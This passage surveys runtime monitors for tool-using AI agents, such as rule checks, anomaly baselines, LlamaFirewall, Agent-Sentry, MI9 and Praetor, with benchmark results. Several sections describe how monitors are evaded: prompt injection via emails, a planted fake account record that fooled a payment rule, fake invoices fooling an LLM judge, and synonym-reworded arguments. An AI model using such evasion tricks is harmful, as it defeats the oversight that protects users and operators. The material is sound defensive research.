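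VIGIL and ContrAgent both draw on a result that the computer scientist Fred Schneider published in 2000. As Li and colleagues summarise it, a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Here "safety" has a technical meaning. A requirement $P$ is a safety property if every run $\tau$ that breaks it has some opening part $u$ after which no continuation $v$ can repair the damage:

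$$\tau \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\,u \text{ (a prefix of } \tau)\;\; \forall v:\; uv \not\models P$$

The symbol $\not\models$ means "does not satisfy". The approval rule is a safety property because once the agent has paid $340 without approval, no later event can make that payment compliant. The monitor can stop the run just before the payment.

Suppose the shop also requires the agent to send a confirmation after every refund, without setting a deadline:

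$$\Box\bigl(\text{refund}(x)\Rightarrow \Diamond^{+}\,\text{confirmed}(x)\bigr)$$

where $\Diamond^{+}$ means "at some later step". After a refund the confirmation is missing, but the agent might send it next. This remains true however many other things the agent does first, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it can be sure that the agent has broken the rule. Stopping the run would make matters worse, since the customer would then certainly get no confirmation. IDES had a similar difficulty with users who did too little.

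The shop can change the requirement or give the monitor more powers. Xiao and colleagues describe a stricter rule that requires the step to be the agent's next action, so ContrAgent can reject anything else. The agent could still end the run without acting. When the rule has no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished obligations at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent doesn't meet them. A monitor could also send the confirmation itself, perhaps with AgentSpec's option to run another action. Schneider's result doesn't cover such a monitor, because it concerns monitors that can only stop a run.

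### The case for rules alone

The shop may not need a learned part if rules can enforce most of what it cares about. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) makes the strongest case for relying on rules wherever possible. It criticizes safety training and LLM judges because they make violations rarer but can't rule them out, and a company may be unable to accept even one leaked patient database or irreversible payment. The same criticism applies to a learned baseline, since an anomaly score can't guarantee that a forbidden action will never happen.

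To find out how much written rules can enforce, Hong and colleagues examined each requirement in the policies for three benchmarks. They counted a requirement as enforceable if ordinary program code could plausibly guarantee it.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Enforceable requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
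| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Most of these checks compare a call with stored data, for example by confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others restrict the format of the agent's output, require a hard-coded confirmation from the user, or replace the agent's message with fixed text. The other five requirements, all in MedAgentBench, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking.

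This suggests that many agents don't need anything as elaborate as VIGIL, but the number of temporal rules depends partly on how a company stores its records. If the shop keeps approvals in a database, the refund tool can check for one before paying, and the temporal rule becomes a check on a single call. The monitor has to search the trace when the approval is recorded nowhere else.

The 33 requirements that rules can't enforce concern matters such as tone, invented information, the order of topics in a conversation and common sense. For instance, one airline policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but code can't reliably recognise explicit requests. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but it would frustrate a customer who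 asks to be "reimbursed for the delay".

They also ran agents with the full policy in the prompt, with and without the checks. Without the checks, between 20% and 78% of tasks included at least one violation that code could have prevented. On the airline tasks, the figure was 52% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5. With the checks, the figure was necessarily zero, because they reject exactly the calls that count as violations.

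With the rules enforced, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks. Both models also made small gains on the airline tasks, but these could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message after a blocked call helps the agent find a permitted alternative. Rules therefore need not make an agent less useful, at least when they are accurate and come with an explanation.

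The 74% figure is a share of written requirements, so it doesn't count harms that no rule covers, such as the hundred $199 refunds. It also comes from agents with narrow jobs and policies precise enough to analyse. Hong and colleagues surveyed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% didn't state verifiable requirements. Language models generated the MedAgentBench policy for the study, and Hong and colleagues built no checks for ten of its enforceable requirements because that would have taken medical expertise. The shop can probably list its refund rules in an afternoon, but a company would struggle to write such a list for a general-purpose assistant.

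### Perfect scores under controlled conditions

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) reports no false alarms from C-Trace, a rule-based monitor that enforces four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. An agent needs consent before it processes personal data for a given purpose, unless another legal basis applies. It may use data only for declared purposes and give a tool only the data needed for the job, and it may not disclose a person's data after a deletion request. Consent counts only if the application has recorded it, so a customer's claim to have agreed earlier is not enough.

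Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, for retail, air travel, medical records and bank onboarding. All four ran on GPT-4o mini and were set up to carry out every request, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't inflate the monitor's results. C-Trace let no violations through in 1,600 attack dialogues and raised no alarms in 400 harmless ones. Half of the harmless dialogues were deliberately tricky, such as those in which users volunteered sensitive information.

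These zeros depend on correct labels. A component called the extractor marks each event with the kinds of personal data it contains, and the main test treated its output as exact. The program that decided whether an attack had succeeded read the same trace and policy as the monitor. The result therefore confirms that the rules' logic works, but it doesn't show how often C-Trace would make mistakes with real customers.

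Kahani and colleagues then made the labels less reliable. When each label had a 10% chance of disappearing, up to 12% of the violations of a given type got through. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, the false-positive rate reached 16% for the retail agent. At a 50% error rate, the maximums were 60% for missed violations and 54% for false positives. The sample was also small. Each agent handled only 50 ordinary requests, and a monitor that wrongly flags 6% of such requests would still raise no alarm in 50 requests about one time in twenty.

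### Five rules on other people's recordings

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results when they replayed runs that other researchers had recorded. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending information out, or operating a device or changing its settings. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that the agent reads. Others came from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a chain of seemingly harmless tool calls leads to a harmful one.

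| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

A shop that blocked nearly three in ten legitimate runs would soon switch the monitor off. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking them. Four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so faulty software doesn't explain the result.

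The main problem is that the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and sends no further messages, so nobody can approve a proposed action. A rule that requires approval before payment therefore flags every payment, as a list of forbidden words would. On the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs. STAC allows several user messages, but only three of its 483 chains include an approval before the harmful step. It also contains no benign runs, so it yields a detection rate of 71.8% but no false-positive rate.

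These recordings also lack real timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule that an approval must be less than 24 hours old. Kekatos and colleagues could demonstrate such rules only on logs they had written themselves. The replay therefore tested temporal rules on data that lacked most of the history those rules need.

The 29.3% probably overstates the false-positive rate for a shop that records its managers' approvals. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 customer-service runs from τ-bench and found that in 52.5% of them, the user had given explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so they couldn't measure how many attacks the same rules would catch.

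More specific rules helped even with the existing data. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags a payment only if the recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account records. The share of benign runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70%. This comparison included only 25 benign runs, but the new rule removed 75 false alarms across 700 benign banking runs with various models.

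Xiao and colleagues report far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo. Their contracts cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models and wrongly blocked only 0.8% of useful work. However, the contracts' lists of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. The refund agent has no reference solutions, so the shop would have to use its order records to determine where each customer's money should go.

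The two teams' results differ even more on R-Judge, which contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Xiao and colleagues wrote their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, which may explain much of the gap. An organization should therefore expect results closer to ContrAgent's only if it already knows which risks it faces.

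An attacker who can add text to the trace a rule checks may be able to fool the rule. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line to the material the agent read, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker as a known recipient. With that line present, the new payment rule missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if a look-up made by the agent had returned the name. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and neither detection nor the false alarm rate got worse. An attacker who controls the look-up tool could still get past the rule.

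## Running a learned part and a rule part side by side or in sequence

When a team checks its agent against both a learned baseline and written rules, sometimes only one of the two checks raises an alarm. There are several ways to combine the two results into one decision.

### Ways to join two verdicts

Suppose a customer asks for a $150 refund. The agent looks up the order, exports the customer's data and pays the refund. The export has a surprise of 6.6 bits, above the shop's threshold of 6, so the learned part raises an alarm. The rule part raises no alarm because the shop's only rule concerns refunds above $200.

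A monitor with a learned part and a rule part can raise an alarm when either part fires or only when both do. With fixed thresholds, the first method catches every bad run that at least one part catches, but it also raises every false alarm that at least one part raises. The second method produces fewer false alarms but misses any bad run that only one part detects.

A majority vote needs at least three checks, since two can tie. If the shop adds an LLM judge, its vote decides the outcome whenever the learned part and the rule part disagree.

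In a cascade, one check decides the clear cases and passes the rest to another, so the order matters. If the rule part runs first, blocking violations and passing all other runs to the baseline, the baseline flags the export. This gives the same result as raising an alarm when either part fires, but the baseline scores fewer runs. If the baseline runs first, clearing ordinary runs and passing unusual ones to the rule part for a final verdict, the export gets through, as it would if the shop required both parts to fire.

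The shop can also block the agent only when it breaks a rule, and use anomaly scores just to flag runs for review. The $150 refund then goes ahead, and a person or an LLM judge examines the run.

The table compares this run with a case where the two parts disagree the other way. In that case, the agent tries to pay $340 before approval at a shop where late approvals are common, and the rule part fires but the baseline doesn't.

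| Method | $150 refund with an unusual export | $340 refund before approval | What settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part fires | Alarm | Alarm | The part that fires |
| Both parts fire | No alarm | No alarm | The part that doesn't fire |
| Majority, with an LLM judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | The judge |
| Cascade, rules first | Alarm | Alarm | The part that fires |
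| Cascade, baseline first | No alarm | No alarm | The part that doesn't fire |
| Rules block, scores prompt a look | Paid, then examined | Blocked | The rule part, until someone looks |

The last method suits the kettle recall, because the high score takes up some staff time but customers still get their money. But a fraudster who stays within the rules also gets paid until someone looks. If the shop's staff check unusual runs on Fridays, most of the $19,900 in $199 refunds may be gone by then.

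A part may also fail to return a verdict in time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a framework that connects several monitors to one agent and requires the designer to plan for this. A fail-open policy lets the action proceed without the missing verdict, and a fail-closed policy blocks the action.

### Two monitors on one workflow

In a small experiment published in October 2026, Ferrando used AgenticRV to run two monitors on a workflow that repaired a faulty computer system and then sent a report outside the organisation. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if an approval had occurred within the last six recorded steps and a backup within the last three. It also rejected reports that other software had labelled as secret. A content monitor compared each report's destination with a list of permitted addresses and searched the text for a secret key.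 AgenticRV blocked a request if either monitor rejected it.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Content monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden address and a secret report with the wrong label. The content monitor missed two repairs that lacked a valid approval. Both monitors caught the other two unsafe requests.

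Both monitors were rule-based, so the experiment didn't test a learned part. Ferrando also wrote the action sequences in advance instead of having a language model choose them, and included unsafe requests that only one monitor had the information to catch. The zeros show that joint control works mechanically, but not how much a second monitor would add in ordinary use.

A further test, which required an approval for the same incident as the report, shows more about what can go wrong. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the temporal monitor's input, the monitor allowed a report about one incident after an approval for another. When the monitor received no record of approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. The shop's rule part would make the same mistakes without order numbers or approval records, however carefully the shop had joined it to a baseline.

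The shop also has to decide whether a blocked attempt should count against the rest of the run. A monitor that stays in a "violated" state after an unapproved refund attempt will keep rejecting the refund even after a manager approves it. Ferrando's temporal monitor checked only whether the current request was allowed, so the workflow could send a harmless report after AgenticRV had blocked a secret one.

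Running several quick checks side by side adds little delay. Adding eight monitors that gave instant verdicts, where there had been none, lengthened a tool call by about 0.9 milliseconds. A slow monitor, such as an LLM judge, would add much more time.

### LlamaFirewall

Meta uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of checks for agents, in its own production systems. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe three main parts:

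| Part | What it examines | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | Text from users and tools, for phrases that attackers use to override an agent's instructions | Trained classifier |
| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning and actions, for departures from the user's goal | LLM judge |
| CodeShield | Code the agent writes, for insecure patterns | Written rules |

Developers can add their own checks to LlamaFirewall by writing text patterns or instructions for a language model. LlamaFirewall combines learned components with rules, but none of its three parts learns a baseline of what is normal for a particular agent.

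CodeShield runs two rule-based checks in sequence. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases, and a more thorough analysis of the rest takes about 300 milliseconds. On code that people had checked by hand, it had 96% precision and 79% recall.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together, counting a run as flagged if either part flagged it. They used public AgentDojo recordings of ten language models, with and without one type of attack.

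| Active parts | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7% overall, which means that false alarms stopped about one in ten tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed, though Chennabasappa and colleagues call the drop modest. Nearly all of that loss came from AlignmentCheck. Adding PromptGuard 2 to it removed more than a third of the remaining successful attacks with little further loss of completed tasks, at least for this type of attack. The test didn't include CodeShield, so it doesn't show what rules add to either part.

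### Agent-Sentry

An LLM judge is too slow and expensive to check every routine tool call, but a cascade can reserve it for the difficult ones. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) uses this approach against attacks in which instructions hidden in an email or web page redirect the agent. It tracks where each value in a tool call came from. A bank account number, for example, might come from the user's request, the company's records or an outsider's email. The agent reports these sources itself, so Agent-Sentry also searches outsiders' text for the values.

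The first stage is a classifier made of many small decision trees. It uses 17 features, including the preceding tools and the share of values from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability $p$ that an action is malicious:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & p<0.33\\ \text{pass to the next stage} & 0.33\le p<0.66\\ \text{block} & p\ge 0.66\end{cases}$$

The next stage is an allowlist of values from earlier harmless runs, such as accounts the agent has paid before. It can allow an action or pass it on, but it can't block one. The prose description requires a value to be on the list and to come from a trusted source, while the published formula requires only one of the two. If an attacker's email named an account that the shop has paid before, the formula would allow the payment.

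An LLM judge decides the remaining cases. Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to pay $340 to the account in a customer's email. The classifier might label this ambiguous because the account number comes from an outsider, and a new account isn't on the allowlist. The judge receives the employee's request, the proposed payment and an excerpt of the email. It should allow an account number that appears in an ordinary description of the claim, and block one that comes with an order to "use this account instead". Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing fake invoice can defeat this check. They also assume that the user is trustworthy, so they don't consider fraud by customers who give the agent instructions directly.

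The classifier built by Sequeira and colleagues learns from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so it is not a baseline of harmless behaviour alone, although they describe their method as learning the bounds of legitimate behaviour. They also built a rule-based version of the first stage with eleven hand-written tests. Single tests made too many errors, so a program searched labelled runs for combinations that occurred only in harmless calls or only in malicious ones. The rule-based version therefore also takes part of its logic from data.

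Sequeira and colleagues compared the two versions on 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks, involving seven agents for jobs such as banking, travel and shopping:

| First stage | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Decisions sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% | 3.1% |
| Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% | 31.0% |

The two versions blocked almost the same share of attacks, but the rules stopped about three times as many harmless runs as the learned part and needed the judge ten times as often. Both were tested on the same runs, but only as alternatives, so the comparison doesn't show whether using both in the first stage would work better.

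The attacks also reuse a pool of only 63 attacker goals from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, so the classifier may do worse when an attacker has a goal outside that pool. On 670 runs of the two benchmarks' original tasks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the attacks and allowed about 95% of the harmless runs. In all these tests the monitor judged recorded runs, so the results don't show whether a blocked agent would find another way to carry out the attack.

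### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection runs its checks in sequence, starting with a statistical one. In September 2026, it was in private preview for agents that run on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a lightweight first pass scans all the traffic for unusual sessions, and a language model then examines those sessions in depth. If a case needs more scrutiny, a further check analyses individual tool calls.

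In Google's example, an agent has a tool for listing a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the list, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This may cause no error and violate no explicit policy. The first pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive, and the language model classifies the pattern as systematic copying. The system then reports a critical problem with a 95% probability and recommends measures such as limiting how often that user can call the tool.

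This arrangement saves money because the language model reads only a fraction of the sessions, but it never reads the ones that the first pass misses. If the refund agent usually pays before approval, for example, the first pass may miss those sessions because they look statistically ordinary. A written rule requiring approval before payment would catch them. Google was still developing a feature that would let customers define their own detectors in plain language alongside deterministic rules, and test them on past traffic.

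The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't delay the request it examines. A developer can use its findings to block later tool calls or stop a later turn of the conversation. In the catalogue example, some of the pages would probably have left the company by then. Help Net Security gives no detection or false-positive rates, so the product can't be compared with Agent-Sentry.

### MI9's events and rules

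MI9 treats a broken rule as a violation and an anomaly as a reason for suspicion. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, designed the framework at the bank Barclays to govern agents built with different software. Adapters translate each agent's activity into a common event format with three categories:

- Cognitive events record changes in the agent's plans, goals and memory, such as setting the goal of refunding order 1041.
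- Action events record tool calls and other effects on the outside world, such as the payment.
- Coordination events record exchanges with people and other agents, such as the request for a manager's approval.

Every event also carries the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policies that apply to it. Some agent software exposes mainly action events, so MI9 has much less to check.

In a later workshop version of the work, Wang and colleagues write a rule as

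$$R=\langle P_{\text{start}},\,P_{\text{seq}},\,\Delta_{\max}\rangle$$

where $P_{\text{start}}$ is the event that activates the rule, $P_{\text{seq}}$ is the sequence of events it requires and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the time limit. MI9 turns each rule into a finite-state machine, much as ContrAgent does. In one example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". A manager's approval within 60 seconds completes the sequence, and its absence counts as a violation.

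For a refund, this rule would prevent harm only if MI9 held the payment while it waited. Otherwise the alarm would come a minute after the money was sent. MI9 also keeps one machine per agent rather than per order, so if the refund agent handled two orders within the same minute, an approval for one might satisfy the rule for the other unless the rule also matched the order numbers. Ferrando's experiment produced this kind of error when the incident numbers were missing.

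Wang and colleagues claim that events arriving late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. This is hard to reconcile with the 60-second rule. If a manager approved a transfer in time but the record of the approval reached MI9 after the deadline, the machine could report a violation that hadn't happened.

### MI9's baselines and containment

MI9 keeps a baseline for each of the agent's goals, made up of the frequencies of events, tools and sequences. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the baseline frequencies $p_i$ with recent frequencies $q_i$:

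$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the refund agent's record, 70% of look-ups led to a reply, 29% to a refund and 1% to an export. If the recent shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.11. If exports rise only from 1% to 2% and replies fall from 70% to 69%, it is about 0.001. The measure detects changes in the agent's overall pattern of actions, but a single harmful export would barely affect it. For continuous quantities such as response times, MI9 tests statistically whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than the baseline.

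MI9 is supposed to check declared changes of goal against the agent's behaviour and outside information before it adopts a new baseline, to guard against false declarations. Wang and colleagues don't describe this check in enough detail to judge how easily a fraudster could get around it.

An escalation controller combines the drift scores with rule violations and permission checks, and then chooses one of four levels of containment:

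| Level | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | It keeps working, with more recording and human checks on high-risk decisions |
| Planning intervention | It can finish its current task but can't set new goals until someone has reviewed it |
| Tool restriction | It loses some tools or gets safer versions, such as read-only access |
| Execution isolation | It works in a simulation, where tool calls have no outside effects |

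MI9 has intermediate levels because stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. For example, shutting down a trading agent halfway through a transaction could leave the bank exposed to losses. MI9 responds more strictly to agents in higher risk tiers. It assigns these tiers by scoring each agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, such as planning and memory.

Drift normally leads to closer monitoring, a review of permissions or human oversight. In an example for an investment bank, a trading agent is monitored if it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, restricted if it accesses an unauthorised financial instrument, and isolated if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. Drift can also lead to restrictions, as in another example where persistent drift leads to limits on the size of trades until a person has reviewed them. MI9 provides a way to resolve disagreements,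 but each organisation still has to make the hardest choices, which are the weights and thresholds.

### MI9's synthetic evaluation

Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two combinations of existing logging and policy software on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, of which 362 were harmless.

| System | Violations detected | Types of violation covered | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 57.8% |
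| OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | 94.0% | 84.4% | 11.6% |
| LangSmith with Open Policy Agent | 68.5% | 60.5% | 2.0% |

These figures are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform on real agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated the scores, so it is unclear how much the results measure MI9's mechanisms rather than the language models' account of them. The competing systems also lacked MI9's events about goals and memory, so the comparison partly favours MI9 because it had more information.

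Wang and colleagues calculated their reported "false positive rate" of 0.0121% in an unusual way, dividing false alarms by all alarms instead of by the number of good runs. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often MI9 would interrupt the shop's legitimate refunds.

The mix of scenarios doesn't match MI9's stated purpose very well. One of the four risks MI9 is meant to address is agents gaining unauthorised permissions through delegation, but only nine scenarios involved any escalation of privileges. The published scores are for MI9 as a whole, so they don't show what the baselines add to the rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live systems and against attackers who target the monitor itself.

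### Rules that use anomaly scores

A designer can write rules about the baseline's measurements instead of joining two finished verdicts. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for this kind of monitoring, in which a single component computes baselines and applies detection rules. AEBA is one person's proposal, submitted as an Internet-Draft (a working document) to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and the August 2026 revision expires in February 2027.

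AEBA calls for two baselines, with recommended periods of 24 hours and 90 days. A large difference between them can trigger a rule. Comparing them would help detect the gradual changes in behaviour that worried the designers of IDES.

The April revision also includes a measure of how concentrated an agent's payments are. One option is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each recipient's share of the payments. If the shop pays 84 refunds in a week to 84 different customers, the index is about 0.01. Another hundred refunds to a single account would raise it to about 0.30. A rule against sudden rises in this index would flag the $199 refunds.

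Sharif concedes that AEBA can't detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline. The shop's approval rule could still catch some of it.

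## Turning recorded behaviour into rules

Some monitors derive their rules from recorded runs instead of relying on people to write them. The learned part identifies the steps the agent normally takes, and the rule part blocks or reports any other steps.

### A graph of permitted steps

Suppose the shop has collected runs of its refund agent that look harmless, and they follow four patterns:

- look up the order, email the customer
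- look up the order, pay, email the customer
- look up the order, email the customer to ask for a photo, pay, email the customer
- look up the order, get approval, pay, email the customer

The monitor can merge these runs into a graph that lists what may follow each step:

| Last step | Permitted next steps |
|---|---|
| Start | Look up |
| Look up | Email, pay, get approval |
| Get approval | Pay |
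| Pay | Email |
| Email | Pay, end |

If the agent looks up an order and then deletes the customer's account, the monitor rejects the run because the graph contains no such path, even though nobody wrote a rule about deleting accounts. Unlike a baseline that scores each step, the graph only determines whether a step is allowed. If ten look-ups in a thousand led to a data export, the monitor would accept an export just as it would accept a reply.

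The graph also allows the agent to refund one order repeatedly by alternating between "pay" and "email". No recorded run contained two payments, but the graph tracks only the last step, and "pay" sometimes follows "email". It allows a $340 refund straight after the look-up as well, because small refunds take that route and the graph doesn't include amounts.

### Levels and conditions in TraceAegis

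Agents often do the steps of the same job in different orders, and a monitor should not treat each order as a separate pattern. *TraceAegis* gives the example of a clinic agent that extracts keywords from a patient's description, analyses them and then consults the relevant departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

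TraceAegis deals with this by sorting the tools into levels. A tool's level depends on its earliest position in any recorded run. In the clinic, the keyword tool is on level 1, the analysis tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level count as interchangeable if the record contains them in both orders. TraceAegis then splits each run into chains that go down one level at a time, so a visit to two departments becomes two chains with the same beginning.

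Next, it attaches conditions to the chains. One run might show that knee pain led to orthopaedics, and another that arm pain did. A language model summarises all the examples of a chain into a single rule, such as "knee or arm pain may lead to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis checks a new run for two kinds of anomaly. A structural anomaly is a chain that doesn't fit the record, such as consulting a department before extracting any keywords. If the chain fits, TraceAegis checks for a semantic anomaly, meaning that the chain's conditions don't hold, as when foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

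The developers, at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs each for the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal runs contained new, malicious sequences, and the other half contained familiar sequences with small changes to the request or to a tool's response. The table compares the F1 scores of five language models judging the runs on their own and as part of TraceAegis.

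| Model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The mined rules helped every model, but the false-positive rate varied widely between them. The published scores imply that half the test runs were abnormal, and that the false-positive rate on the clinic runs was about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma 3. A team that chose a cheap model for this job could get so many false alarms that the monitor would be unusable.

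Badly mined rules can be worse than no rules. When the developers removed the levels, the F1 on the clinic runs fell to 0.50 with GPT-OSS and 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3, which is worse than either model did alone. In one example, the language model had merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule and left the oncology visit out of one of the rule's conditions.

The developers also planted attacks on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. *TraceAegis* reports that the monitor caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. This test is more realistic than the generated runs, but its 94% recall doesn't measure false alarms. Adapting the method to a new job also takes work because, as Zavrak notes, it needs labelled templates for each scenario.

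### Praetor's limits on arguments

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, describes Praetor, a firewall that addresses both faults of the simple refund graph. Each state in Praetor's graph consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it:

$$s_j=\bigl(t_j,\;(t_{j-3},\,t_{j-2},\,t_{j-1})\bigr)$$

where $t_j$ is the tool in the $j$-th call. An email sent after a payment is therefore a different state from an email that asks for a photo, and only the second may lead to a payment. This stops the repeated refunds.

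Praetor also learns limits on the arguments for each permitted step. For a number, it takes the recorded values $x$ and accepts anything in the range

$$\bigl[\min x-0.05\,|\min x|,\;\; \max x+0.05\,|\max x|\bigr]$$

Suppose the shop's recorded refunds range from $8 to $199 when the agent pays straight after the look-up, and from $210 to $900 when it asks for approval first. Praetor then accepts $7.60 to $208.95 in the first case and $199.50 to $945 in the second. It blocks the unapproved $340 refund, so the learned ranges roughly reproduce the shop's rule. But it would allow an unapproved refund of $205 and block an approved one of $1,000.

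For text, Praetor computes the average embedding of the recorded values and accepts new text that is about as close to that average as the recorded values were. It requires an exact match for categories and for arguments that someone has marked as sensitive, such as file paths. But it doesn't record what the tools return. If a manager refuses a refund and the agent pays anyway, the tool names and arguments look the same as they would if the manager had approved it.

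Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, and compared it with Aegis, a firewall unrelated to TraceAegis. Aegis uses 22 attack patterns and a statistical baseline but doesn't track the order of calls within a run. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded across customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration.

| Defence | All attacks | Multi-step data theft |
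|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Aegis | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Praetor | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A plain list of known tools would have stopped some of the attacks that Praetor's graph stopped. In customer service, 42% of the attempts at multi-step theft ended at a tool that never appeared in the harmless runs. In operating-system tasks, which had 45 tools instead of 15, that share was only 15%, and most of Praetor's detections depended on the order of calls.

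The harmless runs came from a different benchmark, ToolBench, so some of the difference between harmless and malicious runs may come from the benchmarks themselves. Praetor caused 2% of harmless tasks to fail. If that figure comes from the 100 runs that Dang held back for testing false positives, it means two failures, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

A longer memory can stop more attacks but make more harmless tasks fail. Dang built another set of attacks that open with three harmless steps. All of them succeeded when Praetor's memory held one earlier tool, 45% when it held two, and none when it held three. When it held five, the share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 7.1%, because each state had fewer recorded examples. Three may look like the best setting partly because the attacks opened with three harmless steps.

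Praetor did less well with agents whose work varies more. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. Malicious arguments reworded with synonyms got past the text limits 18% of the time. Dang therefore recommends exact lists for sensitive arguments, though someone still has to decide which arguments are sensitive.

### Small state machines and frequent failure

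*Automata from Agent Traces* tests the simplest kind of graph on twelve public datasets. Its state machines track only the last step, like the refund graph, and have between 7 and 43 states. The main machines were built from failed runs as well as successful ones, so staying inside the graph shows only that a run resembles earlier ones, whether they succeeded or failed. The share of a run that fitted the graph predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

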